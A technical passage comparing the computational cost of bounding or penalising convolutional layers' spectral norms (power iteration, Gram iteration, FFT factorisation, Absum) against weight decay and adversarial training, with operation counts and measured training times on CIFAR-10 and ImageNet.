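A version of power iteration finds $\|K\|_\sigma$, with computation per round that grows as $c^2h^2$, like that of a weight penalty. The bound holds for zero padding, and an adapted form covers larger strides. However, the bound can be up to $h$ times too high, and the error varies between filters. It gives exactly 1 for the averaging filter and 13.3 for the Laplacian, whose true norm is 8. A developer therefore cannot correct the error by loosening the cap by one fixed factor.

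### The 2025 improvement to the exact method

van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025), in *LFA applied to CNNs*, compute all the singular values faster. Because a 3 by 3 filter has only nine weights, they calculate its response at each frequency as a sum of nine terms, without a fast Fourier transform (FFT). This removes the $\log n$ term from the operation count.

The saving is modest because the new method still needs the factorisations. In the example layer, $\log n$ is 5 and $c$ is 64, so the count falls by about 7%. On a 16-core processor, for a layer with 16 channels and a 256 by 256 input, the new method reduced the time from 2.51 to 2.30 seconds. At a width of 16,384, it reduced the time from 181 to 125 minutes, partly because it stores its results in an order that speeds up the factorisation. At widths of 4 and 8, which are common deep inside CIFAR-10 networks, the older method was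 faster.

The new method also assumes wrap-around borders. On a 4 by 4 input, van Betteray and colleagues found that its singular values differed clearly from the zero-padded ones, but the differences faded as the input grew. The method is useful for studying a layer's whole spectrum, but capping the norm does not require computing all of it.

The table compares the operation counts for the example layer, again without constant factors:

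| Method | Cost grows as | Operations | Zero padding | Stride above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, L1, Absum | $c^2h^2$ | 37,000 | no effect on cost | no effect on cost |
| Bound of Grishina and colleagues | $c^2h^2$ | 37,000 per round | valid | valid if adapted |
| Power iteration, as in FastClip | $c^2h^2n^2$ | 38 million per round | correct | correct |
| Method of van Betteray and colleagues | $c^3n^2$ | 270 million | approximate | not treated |
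| FFT and factorisation | $c^2n^2(c+\log n)$ | 290 million | approximate | needs an extension |
| Gram iteration, 2023 version | $c^2n^2(c+\log n)$ | 290 million per round | approximate | not treated |

### Times in actual training

Delattre and colleagues measured several of these methods under equal conditions. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in batches of 256 and penalised every convolution whose norm exceeded a target, recomputing the norms during training:

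| Regulariser | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4 |
| Weight decay | 11.4 |
| Norm from Gram iteration | 31.9 |
| Norm bound from *Fantastic Four* | 38.4 |
| Norm from power iteration on the layer | 95.0 |
| Norm from exact factorisation | about 6,750 |

Weight decay added no measurable time. Absum was not tested, but it has a similar operation count and should take about as long. Exact factorisation was too slow to finish the training.

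That last figure is consistent with the 2019 timings. An epoch here has 196 steps, so each computation of the exact norms took about 34 seconds, roughly as long as three epochs without a penalty. If the norms had been computed only once every 100 steps, an epoch would have taken roughly 80 seconds, seven times as long as one without a penalty.

FastClip needs only one round of power iteration per step, so the 95 seconds for power iteration do not apply to it. On ImageNet, with four V100 processors, an epoch took 782 seconds with Gram iteration and 746 with weight decay. The relative slowdown is smaller on ImageNet, probably because ordinary training takes much more computation per step on large images.

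Delattre and colleagues also timed a single calculation for all layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Gram iteration took 0.039 seconds, *Fantastic Four* 0.50, power iteration with 100 rounds 0.71 and exact factorisation 185. *Fantastic Four* was also less accurate than Gram iteration. Multiplying the norms of successive layers to bound the whole network compounds the errors, and the resulting bound was 88 times the reference value for *Fantastic Four*, compared with 1.5 times for Gram iteration. For one layer, *Fantastic Four* gave a norm of 2.03, below the reference of 2.05, because it relies on power iteration, which can stop below the true value.

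### Does Absum's speed still matter?

Limiting the spectral norm takes much less computation than it did in 2019. Over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, the penalty based on Gram iteration would add a little over an hour to a 38-minute training run. Computing the norms only once every 100 steps would add almost no time. Speed alone is therefore no longer a good reason to choose Absum over a limit on the spectral norm, especially for large images.

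Absum is still the simplest of these methods to implement. It needs no iteration, and image size, padding and stride do not affect how much computation it takes. Kanai and colleagues measured protection against single waves with exact clipping, so it is uncertain whether the fast methods protect as well. FastClip reduces one singular value at a time, and Delattre and colleagues add a penalty to the loss instead of clipping, so either method could produce a different network from exact clipping with the same cap. Nobody appears to have tested the fast methods with single waves or timed them against Absum.

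### Costs outside the timing tables

Finding the right strength can take far more computation than applying the penalty. Kanai and colleagues tried nine strengths for each weight penalty on CIFAR-10, which comes to 3,150 epochs per penalty at 350 epochs per run. No default strength is obvious, since the Absum strength with the best average accuracy against waves was 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on CIFAR-100.

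Testing each of those networks on all 1,024 waves and 10,000 test images also requires over ten million predictions, about as much computation as 68 epochs of training, or a fifth of a full run. A developer could avoid most of this computation by using fewer images or waves when choosing the strength.

Penalties on the input gradient require more computation per training step than weight penalties, because training must first compute the gradient with respect to the image and then differentiate that calculation with respect to the weights. By operation count, this roughly doubles the computation in each step.

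Adversarial training requires even more computation. With the seven attack steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a training step takes about eight times as much computation as usual, or six times if the software skips the weight gradients during the attack. For the ResNet-18 in the table, this would mean roughly 65 to 90 seconds per epoch, two to three times as long as with Gram iteration. Kanai and colleagues used 40 attack steps on MNIST, which increases the computation per training step to about 28 to 41 times the usual amount.

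Weight penalties need much less computation than adversarial training only when the developer already knows a good penalty strength or can find one with a few short runs. Kanai and colleagues trained their adversarial CIFAR-10 networks for only 150 epochs, which took as much computation as between 850 and 1,200 ordinary epochs. One such run took less than half the computation of their nine-run search for an Absum strength. Adversarial training also has settings to tune, but the usual perturbation budget and number of attack steps are a reasonable starting point.

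The choice of regulariser affects training time even less when regularisation is combined with adversarial training. Gram iteration added about 20 seconds to an 11-second epoch, but it would lengthen an epoch of adversarial training by only a quarter to a third.

Weight penalties and spectral norm limits add no computation after training. They change the values of the weights but not their number, so the finished network classifies an image as fast as one trained without them. Other defences add computation every time the network classifies an image. Purification first runs a diffusion model on the image, and ensembles such as those that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained with LOTOS run three or nine networks instead of one.
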